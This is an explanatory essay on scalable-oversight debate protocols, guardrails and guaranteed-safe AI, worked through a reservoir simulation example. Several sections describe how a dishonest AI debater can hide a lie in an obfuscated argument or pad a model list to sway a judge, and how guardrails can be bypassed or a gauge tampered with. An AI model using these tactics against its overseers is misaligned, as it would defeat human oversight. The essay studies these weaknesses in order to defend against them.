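In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described this problem after testing debate with human debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could answer any of them with an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error.

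Suppose the reservoir will overflow in the agreed simulation, and both debaters are confident of this. Alice claims it won't, and supports this with a million sub-results, one for each patch of the valley. Only one is wrong, but it is enough to change the answer, and neither debater knows which it is. If Bob checks one patch at random, he has a one in a million chance of finding the error. Over 10,000 such debates, his chance of finding it at least once is about 1%.

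The judge can't reject every argument of this kind. Suppose the reservoir is safe, Alice's million results are all correct, and Bob falsely insists that one of them must be wrong. The judge hears much the same exchange as before. Checking a result will rarely show whether Alice is honest, because it will almost certainly be right even if she isn't.

Alice can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose she falsely claims that the reservoir will not overflow. She picks a statement that both debaters consider about 50% likely, such as "the soil in the upper valley is saturated in week six". She then claims that the statement is true, and that if it is true, the reservoir will not overflow. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If the soil is saturated, the "if" claim is false, because the reservoir does overflow. If the soil isn't saturated, the claim about the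 soil is false, and the "if" claim counts as true in logic because its condition is not met.

Bob can't tell which claim to challenge unless he knows the state of the soil. Alice then defends each claim with two more, using a new statement that has a 50% chance of being true. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct the two claims so that a true claim always rests on two true ones, and a false claim on one true and one false. The number of claims doubles each round, reaching 1,048,576 after 20 rounds, but only one of them is false.

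Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding any. A dishonest debater can say that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the test's proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They found no similar way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones in the physics debates.

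They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They also believe many important decisions can't be justified by either type of argument.

### Estimating where the errors are

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob, the estimator, an easier job than finding the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the opposite direction. The judge settles the last sub-claim directly.

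If Bob starts with a false estimate, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge. Because the stakes rise each round, an honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost.

In the example with a million patches, Bob can say there is exactly one error, equally likely to be in any patch. Each result is then 99.9999% likely to be right, although the conclusion is certainly wrong. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't pick out a figure that is seriously wrong, and she earns almost nothing. The debaters might reach the patches in six rounds of ten sub-claims, and the error in Bob's estimate for the sub-claim under debate would typically shrink tenfold each round.

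Unfortunately, Bob can say the same thing if all million results are correct. His figures would then each be wrong by one part in a million, and an honest Alice would gain almost nothing by pointing this out. For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, her argument must be stable. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon,$$

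however the errors are related to one another. In the example with a million patches, one error in a random place gives $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000{,}000$ and a conclusion that is certainly wrong, so $\rho$ is a million. If two thirds of the papers on a question support the majority view, $\rho$ is only about 4. To deny that view completely, Bob has to give the supporting papers an average chance of at least one in four of being wrong, and Alice can challenge doubts that large.

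This definition comes from the July 2026 version. An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. In the corrected theorem, a dishonest Alice can't profit from an unstable argument, because Bob can always doubt it. But an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument also loses, so the protocol sometimes rejects true answers.

The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs it with an algorithm that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computing grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

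Barnes was impressed by the proof but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the short post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol, she said she didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. Those examples required telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both is safe but doesn't do that. She also noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, but a claim that needs all $q$ of its parts to be right still has $\rho = q$.

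Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked her to elaborate. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly on learning that such arguments threaten only the protocol's ability to accept true answers. Irving agreed with Barnes. Both would like to see experiments on how often debaters can find stable arguments for what they know, which can't be determined from the theorem.

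This matters for simulations because the most obvious way to split one, halving its transcript, is unstable. Both halves must be right, so $\rho = 2$ at each level. A run of a million steps needs about 20 levels of halving, and $2^{20}$ is about a million. If the debaters can't tell which half is wrong, halving saves them no work compared with checking every step.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

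Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he picks one at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

In the example of the 99 papers, a claim is true if most of them support it. If at most 49 do, Bob's chance of catching Alice in a lie depends on how large a majority she claims.

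| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must be lying about | Chance that one random check finds a lie | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The protocol sets a limit on $\rho$, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it.

Here $\rho$ is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs to make. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is $\rho$. For the 66 papers, he gives each a weight of 1/17, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

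The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose Alice's claim that the reservoir won't overflow depends on the flow of one river and ten streams. An error about the river would overturn her claim, while errors about the streams would do so only if she were wrong about at least five of them. Bob gives the river a weight of 1 and each stream 1/5, for a total of 3, so he checks the river a third of the time and each stream one time in 15. If Alice's answer is wrong, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false sub-claim.

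With $d$ levels of sub-claims, a debate has at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of following a lie to the bottom level, so catching it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. Suppose there are three levels with 99 sub-claims each. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If $\rho$ is 4, each debate has at most a 63/64 chance of missing a lie, and about 290 debates, each with one judgement at the end, would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues note that exact step checking would need only one judgement, but the debaters' computation would still grow with the full 970,299, which is infeasible in most such cases.

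Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are true. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Bob can also follow the same rule against every opponent, while his winning strategy in prover-estimator debate may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

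They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using the answers without inspecting how they are produced. Suppose each of the $d$ levels has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and the judge and an honest Bob work together and ask for $m$ judgements. Some change to the remaining judgements would always reverse the correct answer, yet they would notice it with a probability of at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right 99% of the time with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, they need at least 63 judgements. The protocol needs 290, but the gap comes from a constant factor and doesn't widen quickly as the problem grows.

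### What an explicit model adds

The lower bound assumes a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the interactive proofs for fully explicit programs to human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code of human judgement. An agreed simulator has code that everyone can read, so using one might let debaters do better than the bound, though Li and colleagues don't draw this inference.

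Chen and colleagues offer some support for it. They prove that if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, a single AI system can convince a judge who asks the oracle only one question. Li and colleagues say this result doesn't contradict their bound, because it assumes the oracle has extra mathematical structure.

Polynomials help because they spread an error out. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and two different polynomials of degree below a million agree in fewer than a million places. Suppose Alice must present her million results as points on such a polynomial, and the judge can look up the true polynomial's value at any one of a trillion places. If she changes one result, her polynomial will differ from the true one at almost all of those places, so a random check has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the change.

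But somebody still has to calculate the polynomial, which takes at least as much work as calculating the million results. Irving said in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that encodings like this could make any problem look stable, so the theorem also requires that Alice can answer the sub-claims. Readable code may therefore save the judge a lot of work without helping much with a simulation that nobody can run.

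An agreed model could also help at unstable points, where a mistake could ruin everything that follows. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, says that most practical computations include at least one. An example is the point where a debater spells out what a vague question means before giving evidence. The theorems assume that everyone knows the correct answer at such points, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The assumption is more realistic for the reservoir, because the parties have already agreed on the starting level, the plan and the rules of change.

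An explicit model can also show which pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists if enough independent evidence supports the truth. Their result uses a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann. AISI worries that an AI system could supply a lot of evidence that looks independent but comes from the same source. In a simulation, the parties can check in the code that two runs use separate random numbers. The runs are then independent evidence about what the program implies, but not about the valley, because any fault in the program affects both.

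### Which simulations are stable

In a chaotic simulation, claims about a single path are unstable because small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather simulation double every two days, an error of one millionth reaches full size in about 40 days.

A toy weather model shows the effect. The state of the weather is a number between 0 and 1. Every two days the number doubles and loses its whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4, and it rains whenever the number is 0.8 or more. A starting value of 0.123456 leads to 0.999 and rain on day 40, while 0.123457 leads to 0.047 and a dry day.

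If both debaters can run the program with identical arithmetic, they will agree about day 40, and the judge can check the run step by step. If they can't run it, they have to estimate the states in between. Even an estimate for day 20 would have to be accurate to better than one part in a thousand to be useful for predicting day 40. An honest debater with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily reach the wrong answer, and a dishonest one could hide a lie among the estimates.

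A claim about an average can still hold despite this. Suppose the parties know only that the number starts between 0.12 and 0.13, with every value equally likely. By day 40 this range has stretched to more than 10,000 times the distance from 0 to 1 and wrapped around many times, so the chance of rain is almost exactly 20%. Shifting every starting value by a millionth doesn't noticeably change that chance. The debaters can therefore argue about how often it rains, even though they can't say whether it will rain on day 40.

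How well a claimed average holds up under checking depends on how close it is to the limit. Suppose the parties agree on a list of 1,000 random seeds, and Alice claims that the reservoir overflows in fewer than 150 of the runs, which would put the risk below 15%. Bob checks runs that she reports as safe, never the same one twice.

| Runs Alice says overflow | Fewest false reports if 150 or more really do | Checks needed to catch her 99% of the time |
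|---|---|---|
| 104 | 46 of 896 | About 85 |
| 130 | 20 of 870 | About 180 |
| 149 | 1 of 851 | About 840 |

The last row is the 50-of-99 problem again. If the true risk is 14.9%, an honest Alice has only a very sensitive argument that it is below 15%. She could easily defend the claim that it is below 20%, but the operator didn't ask about that.

Each check in the table is a claim about a single path. If a run is small enough to carry out, the debaters can settle that claim by exact step checking, and splitting the larger claim has saved Bob from running the other 800 or so. If even one run is too large, a claim about 1,000 runs is of little help unless the debaters can find a stable argument about each one. They may be able to if the run depends on a total. For instance, an error in one of a thousand small streams hardly changes the inflow to the reservoir.

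Tipping points are another source of instability. Suppose water starts to erode the dam once it reaches a certain height, and the erosion then continues until the dam fails. Near that height, a small difference in water level can determine whether the valley floods. To predict the outcome of a single run that comes close to the tipping point, the debaters would need to know the level very precisely. This matters less across many runs with random weather, because a small change in rainfall makes the dam fail in only a few more of them.

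Simulating more seasons averages over the weather, but it doesn't make the answer less sensitive to an uncertain quantity that every run shares, such as the level at which erosion starts. The original three-day plan starts at level 6 with the gates shut. If wet days are independent and erosion starts at 10, the dam fails after two wet days, and the risk is 10.4%. If erosion starts at 8, one wet day is enough, and the risk is 48.8%. Because levels in this program rise in steps of 2, even lowering the threshold from 8.1 to 8.0 raises the risk from 10.4% to 48.8%.

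The parties can make the claim more stable by including their uncertainty about the dam in the model. If they think there is a 5% chance that erosion starts at 8, the overall risk is

$$0.95 \times 10.4\% + 0.05 \times 48.8\% \approx 12.3\%.$$

This figure changes gradually with the 5% chance, and the plan passes as long as that chance is below about 12%. The simulation can't supply the probability, so debaters have to argue about it using evidence such as surveys of the dam and records of similar ones. If they can't agree on whether the chance is below 12%, the judge may have to decline to answer.

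## Acting when the models still disagree

The operator has to open the gates or keep them shut even if the debate ends without an agreed model. Suppose nobody has had time to go through the rainfall records, so the parties give even odds to the model in which wet days are independent and the one in which rain comes in spells. The limit on the risk of an overflow is still 15%. The table also gives the risk of a shortage, which here means a level below 6 at the end of the third day.

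| Plan | Overflow, independent days | Overflow, rain in spells | Shortage, independent days | Shortage, rain in spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gates shut | 10.4% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Release 2 units today | 0.8% | 7.2% | 51.2% | 64.8% |

### Four rules for one decision

The operator could average the two models, which puts the risk with the gates shut at 14.0%, so the plan passes. If both models are equally likely to be right, 14.0% is the right probability to act on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 proposal for a safer kind of AI, recommends considering all plausible explanations, because ignoring uncertainty about which one is right can make predictions wrong and overconfident.

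But the average is only just under the limit. It exceeds the limit once the spells model has more than 64% of the weight, and if that model is true, five or six days of records would typically give it that much. If every model gets equal weight, a debater who wants the plan rejected could also raise the average to 15.8% by submitting three nearly identical versions of the spells model.

Another rule is to go by the worst case. The operator looks only at the 17.6% and rejects the plan. This rule requires no weights, and adding near-copies of a model makes no difference, but a single extra model can change the decision.

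The judge could also decline to answer and leave the decision to people, who would see both figures and might know something that neither model includes. But it may rain while they deliberate, and if the gates stay shut, the operator is following the plan that the judge declined to approve.

The last rule is to look for a plan that passes in both models. Releasing 2 units does, and it passes with either time step. Releasing 1 unit would pass in the daily program, but it failed in the spells model with six-hour steps. The engineers therefore don't have to agree about the rain or the time step.

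In the spells model, releasing the water removes 10.4 points of flood risk, but losing that water adds 64.8 points of shortage risk. A flood therefore has to be more than 6.2 times as bad as a shortage to justify the release, compared with 5.3 times in the independent model. A town that considers a flood ten times as bad can release the water without settling which model is right. If it considers a flood only six times as bad, the choice depends on which model is right.

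### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a formal version of the worst-case rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could go against that member, so the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives. The true probability of harm can't exceed that estimate.

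Real theories are not all equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues consult only some of them. They rank the theories by their posterior, which is the probability of each one given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

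Suppose the independent model has a posterior of 60%, the spells model has 36%, and a third model, in which a wet day follows a wet day with probability 0.9, has 4%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the third model is excluded, and the bound for releasing 2 units is 7.2%. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, the third model is included, and the release fails because that model gives three wet days in a row a probability of 16.2%.

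The bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average. For example, suppose the independent model is true, both rain models start at 50%, and yesterday was wet. The reciprocal starts at 2. If today is wet, which has probability 0.2, the true model's posterior falls to 25% and the reciprocal rises to 4. If today is dry, the posterior rises to 67% and the reciprocal falls to 1.5. The average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before.

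A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has probability at most $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and the theory stays on the plausible list.

This requires the true theory to have been on the list from the start, with a reasonable prior. With three equally likely theories and 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 1.7%. With 1,000 theories it has to be below 0.005%, which lets in many more of the alarming theories. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data. It also wouldn't apply to rain that comes in spells, because each day then depends on the one before.

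They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average. The test had up to 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, at the cautious end of the scale.

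### Guardrails since 2024

The later paper *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) bounds what an AI system might do across every causal model compatible with the data. These bounds hold with certainty, but they don't use the data to give some compatible models less weight than others.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. At the reservoir, the result depends on what the operator would do without the guardrail's approval. If the operator would release 2 units, approving the plan to keep the gates shut raises the average risk from 4% to 14%, nearly quadrupling the odds of an overflow. If the operator would keep the gates shut anyway, approval adds no risk, and the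 guardrail would let the plan through however dangerous it was. The paper assumes that withholding is the conservative option and says other cases need a separate analysis. Its guarantee is also relative to the posterior, and it leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard.

A guardrail also has to affect what the system does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave language-model agents predictions of the consequences of their actions. When the agents were free to ignore the predictions, safety scores on digital office tasks rose for two models and fell for two. When a prediction of harm blocked the action, scores rose for all four models, by 2 to 10 points, though the agents used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, blocking reduced the share of confirmed safe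 successes for three of the four.

Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so the interruption itself may have helped. For the reservoir, the results modestly support making the decision rule binding before anyone runs the models, rather than giving the operator two percentages as advice.

### Planning for a river nobody can forecast

Water planners often face disagreements that they can't settle from records in time. One method for such cases is robust decision making, in which planners run each strategy through many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for strategies that do acceptably in most of the futures. They don't have to agree first on which future is likely.

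The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began studying whether it could continue to do so. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) lists what made the study hard, including a severe drought, a wide range of projections for flow and demand, and stakeholders with different priorities.

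The study combined many possible flow records with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, to produce 23,508 futures. It tested, among other things, whether Lake Mead would stay above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the states on the lower river were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. This gave the states a specific condition to discuss, much as the two engineers could ask whether $q$ was above 0.42.

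Stakeholders then put together four portfolios of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One contained only the measures common to two rival portfolios, so most parties could accept it, but it could do less to prevent shortages. Each portfolio listed its measures in order, without fixed dates. A simulated manager started the next measure when the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of flow fell below set thresholds.

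After the study, the states and Reclamation began developing the measures they were least likely to regret. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* extended the approach to several objectives at once, and its researchers hoped the work would help with negotiations over operating rules due by 2026.

The case shows that parties can choose measures while they still disagree about the future. It doesn't show that they can do so without a common model, because every run used Reclamation's simulator of the river. The parties agreed on that simulator and left its inputs open. They also had to choose which futures to include. If planners rank strategies by the share of futures in which they succeed, adding a few thousand dry futures can change the order. In many futures, none of the portfolios was enough.

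### Alarming models

Debaters have a stronger incentive than river planners to add models to the list. Under the worst-case rule, a debater who wants a plan rejected needs only one model in which it fails. In the model with $q = 0.9$, the risk is 19.9% if the gates stay shut and 16.2% if 2 units are released, so both plans fail.

The operator could release 4 units, since even three wet days would then bring the level only to 8. But the engineers have tested the model only for releases of up to 2 units. The town would also run short unless at least two days were wet, and the risk of a shortage is 89.6% in the independent model. If the specification also limits that risk, no plan passes. The operator can't comply by doing nothing, because keeping the gates shut is also a plan. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which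 extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Data can remove some alarming models from the plausible list. If $q$ is really 0.6 and the three models start with equal weight, about five weeks of records would typically remove the one with $q = 0.9$ at 95% confidence. Even with 1,000 models on the list, about 12 weeks should be enough. But a model of a rare flood could stay on the list for centuries.

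Past data cannot count against some alarming models. A debater could propose that everything about the valley is as the engineers believe, except that releasing water next Friday will crack the dam. This model fits every past record as well as the engineers' model does, so the records never change the relative weight of the two. Bengio and colleagues list such models among the open problems in their 2024 paper. The judge can exclude the model by giving it a tiny prior, but the guarantee then offers no protection if the model is true. The parties must again rely on human judgements of plausibility, though this judgement is easy.

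They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work. Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that considers the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor. Given enough time, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the first to cause a given type of event. But nobody could run this agent in its general form, because it may have to consider every model that a computer could simulate.

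*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that asks a mentor for help instead of relying on a posterior. It shows that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. An operator with decades of experience could be such a mentor for a reservoir, but there may be no mentor for a technology that nobody has used before.

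### Averages and omissions

Averaging the models' risk estimates can hide one that is much higher than the rest. If nine equally weighted models put a plan's risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%, and the plan passes a 10% limit. The average may be right, but the operator should also see the 90% estimate. Before acting, the parties should use whatever time they have to investigate the tenth model, because evidence about it could change the decision, unlike evidence about small differences among the other nine.

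None of the four rules helps if every model omits the same thing. Both rain models, for example, omit the new dam upstream, and if that dam sends down 2 units, it cancels the operator's release. The release passed both the average and worst-case tests, the search stopped there, and the judge had no reason to decline because the models agreed.

The parties can add a margin, for example by requiring every plan to pass with 2 extra units of water in the reservoir. This protects them against the dam even if nobody has thought of it. But to pass that test in the spells model, the operator has to release more than 2 units, which increases the risk of a shortage and takes the plan outside the tested range. The margin would also be too small to cover a larger omission.

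### What to watch after the decision

The operator can leave some of the decision until later. Suppose the parties add the option of keeping the gates shut for now and releasing 2 units overnight whenever the level reaches 8. One wet day raises the level from 6 to 8, the overnight release brings it back to 6, and the next wet day raises it to 8 again. In both models, the reservoir never overflows or falls below 6. This plan works like the thresholds in the Colorado study, and it is better than both original plans.

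The trigger is the water level, so it works even if both rain models are wrong. If the upstream dam sends down 2 units on a dry day, the operator sees an 8 on the gauge and opens the gates. But the plan requires gates that work at night and a valley that can take the water just after a wet day.

The parties should also agree beforehand on what would justify reopening the choice of model, because whoever loses the debate will want to reopen it.

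| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A wet day follows a wet day | Multiply the odds on the spells model by 3 and check the verdict again |
| The level rises on a dry day with no known cause | Stop relying on either model and look for a missing source of water |
| A release of 2 units lowers the level by much less than 2 | Check the gates, the gauge and the rule for releases |
| The next plan lies outside the tested range | Test the model there before using it |

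A pair of wet days would raise the weight on the spells model from 50% to 75%, and the average risk of a new three-day plan with the gates shut from 14.0% to 15.8%. The parties can make this change without another debate. A rise on a dry day is more serious, because both models give it a probability of zero. Shifting weight between them can't fix that, so the parties would need a new model.

Triggers that are too sensitive waste effort. If the operator checks ten quantities every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator will get about five false alarms a year. Triggers on slow changes can also go off late. In a follow-up to the Colorado study, Bloom (2015) simulated a planner who at first gave a 25% probability to a severe decline in the river's flow. In a future where that decline was happening, by 2040 she had ruled out a stable supply but still wasn't sure whether the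 decline was moderate or severe.

Someone may also tamper with the gauge. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. No data can distinguish the two as long as the recording works, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail treats both as plausible. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before there is any evidence of its effects.

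### When the warning comes too late

Monitoring works at the reservoir because the operator has a night to respond after the first wet day. If a wet day raised the level by 4, the first one would take it from 6 to 10, and the operator would learn that the plan was wrong only when the reservoir overflowed. The same would happen if the upstream dam released its water on a wet day.

Some mistakes can't be corrected. Plaut and colleagues point out that most learning algorithms rely on trial and error, which is reasonable only if no single mistake does too much harm. An algorithm that makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions has an excellent average, but if that mistake destroys the dam, the other 999 decisions don't make up for it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same point about a self-driving car, which can't undo a crash by driving well afterwards.

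So the choice between the rules should depend partly on whether the operator can reverse the action. An average is reasonable for a small release of water that tomorrow's rain could replace. If the plan could destroy the dam, the worst case among the plausible models is a better guide, even though using it will sometimes rule out a safe plan. The operator can often divide a large action into smaller ones and check the gauge after each. Nobody can do that with a technology that others can copy as soon as it is public, so any evidence for reconsidering the choice of model has to come from tests done before it is public.

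## How the scheme compares with guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI also starts from a world model and a specification that people accept in advance, but it requires a proof that a plan meets the specification instead of a debate about what the model implies. Dalrymple and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2024 for a family of proposals, argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system because testers may miss serious faults. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though evaluators had spent several months on it.

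By their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk.
2. A verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximates them.

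The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it can fail in reality if the model is wrong, just as the result of a debate can. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works inside. People have to trust only the world model, the specification and the verifier.

### Allowing for more than can happen

A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. A plan that is safe under everything such a model allows is also safe in reality.

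Suppose the reservoir engineers know only that $q$, the probability that a wet day follows a wet day, is between 0.1 and 0.7. If the gates stay shut for three days, the risk of an overflow is $0.05 + 0.3q - 0.15q^2$, which rises from 7.9% at $q = 0.1$ to 18.7% at $q = 0.7$. The guaranteed bound is 18.7%, which exceeds the 15% limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. If $q$ is really 0.2, the true risk is 10.4% and the rejection was unnecessary. Releasing 2 units today passes, because an overflow then requires three wet days in a row, which has a probability of at most $0.2 \times 0.7^2$, or 9.8%.

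The bound gets worse if the engineers describe their uncertainty carelessly. The probability that a wet day follows a dry one is $(1-q)/4$, so it ranges from 0.075 to 0.225. A verifier that treated the two probabilities as unrelated would have to allow for 0.7 and 0.225 together, although no value of $q$ produces both. The bound for keeping the gates shut would then be 28%, which is still valid but less useful.

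Including more dangers in the model also makes plans harder to approve. If the dam upstream could release up to 2 units, one wet day may be enough to cause an overflow with the gates shut, and the bound for that plan rises to 52%. The worst value of $q$ is now 0.1, because spreading out the wet days makes at least one wet day in three more likely. The bound for the plan to release 2 units rises to 18.7%, so the verifier rejects both plans.

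Data can narrow the range. If the records contain 50 wet days and 10 of them were followed by another wet day, a standard 95% interval for $q$ runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. The bound for keeping the gates shut falls to 13.3%, and the plan passes. But such intervals miss the true value about one time in 20, so the bound is no longer guaranteed for every possible $q$. The Bayesian bound on harm from the most cautious plausible theory addresses the same problem by including a probability that the bound holds.

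### Where the world model comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Possible example at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | An AI system trained on past decisions about the gates |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network trained on gauge readings |
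| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives known models enough weight | An AI system that proposes rain models, including the one with rainy spells |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The spells model, after hydrologists have checked every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A flow model derived from the laws of fluid motion |
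| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the gate software never sends "open" and "shut" at once |

The ranking doesn't reflect how likely each approach is to work. A level 5 guarantee depends on no facts about the valley, so it can't bound the risk of a flood there. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, for instance by using rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of people.

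Debate can start from a model at level 1, 2 or 3. Debaters can check a run of a black-box simulator as easily as a run of an audited one, since the steps are only arithmetic. The level matters when the parties choose the model, because it's much easier to find a false assumption about rain in a readable program than in the weights of a neural network.

### What a proof certificate looks like

Suppose an AI system claims that the risk with the gates shut is at most 10.4% in the model where wet days are independent. It can support this with a small table of upper limits on the risk, one for each combination of water level and days left.

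| Days left | Level 6 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.104 | not needed |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry must be at least 0.2 times the entry for a level 2 units higher plus 0.8 times the entry for the same level, both with one day fewer left. Level 10 counts as 1, because the dam has overflowed. For the top entry, the sum is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.104, so the check would have failed if the AI system had written 0.09 there. If every entry passes, the top one can't be below the true risk.

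A 120-day season has far too many possible sequences of wet and dry days to list, but the table would need only about 120 rows. Certificates such as this table are useful because they are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs, so people need to understand only that code, not the proof.

Finding certificates for larger systems is a serious obstacle. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. The programme hopes to use neural certificates instead. An AI system trains a second network to replace the table above, and a small trusted program checks that this network satisfies the required conditions everywhere.

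### Debate and proof compared

| | Debate about an agreed model | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program returns a particular answer | The plan meets the specification under everything the model allows |
| Evidence | An opponent failed to refute the answer, and the judge checked a small step | A checker accepted a proof or a bound |
| Who checks | A judge, with an opposing AI system pointing to errors | A small program |
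| Assumption about the AI systems | A debater who could expose an error will do so | None, as far as checking the proof is concerned |
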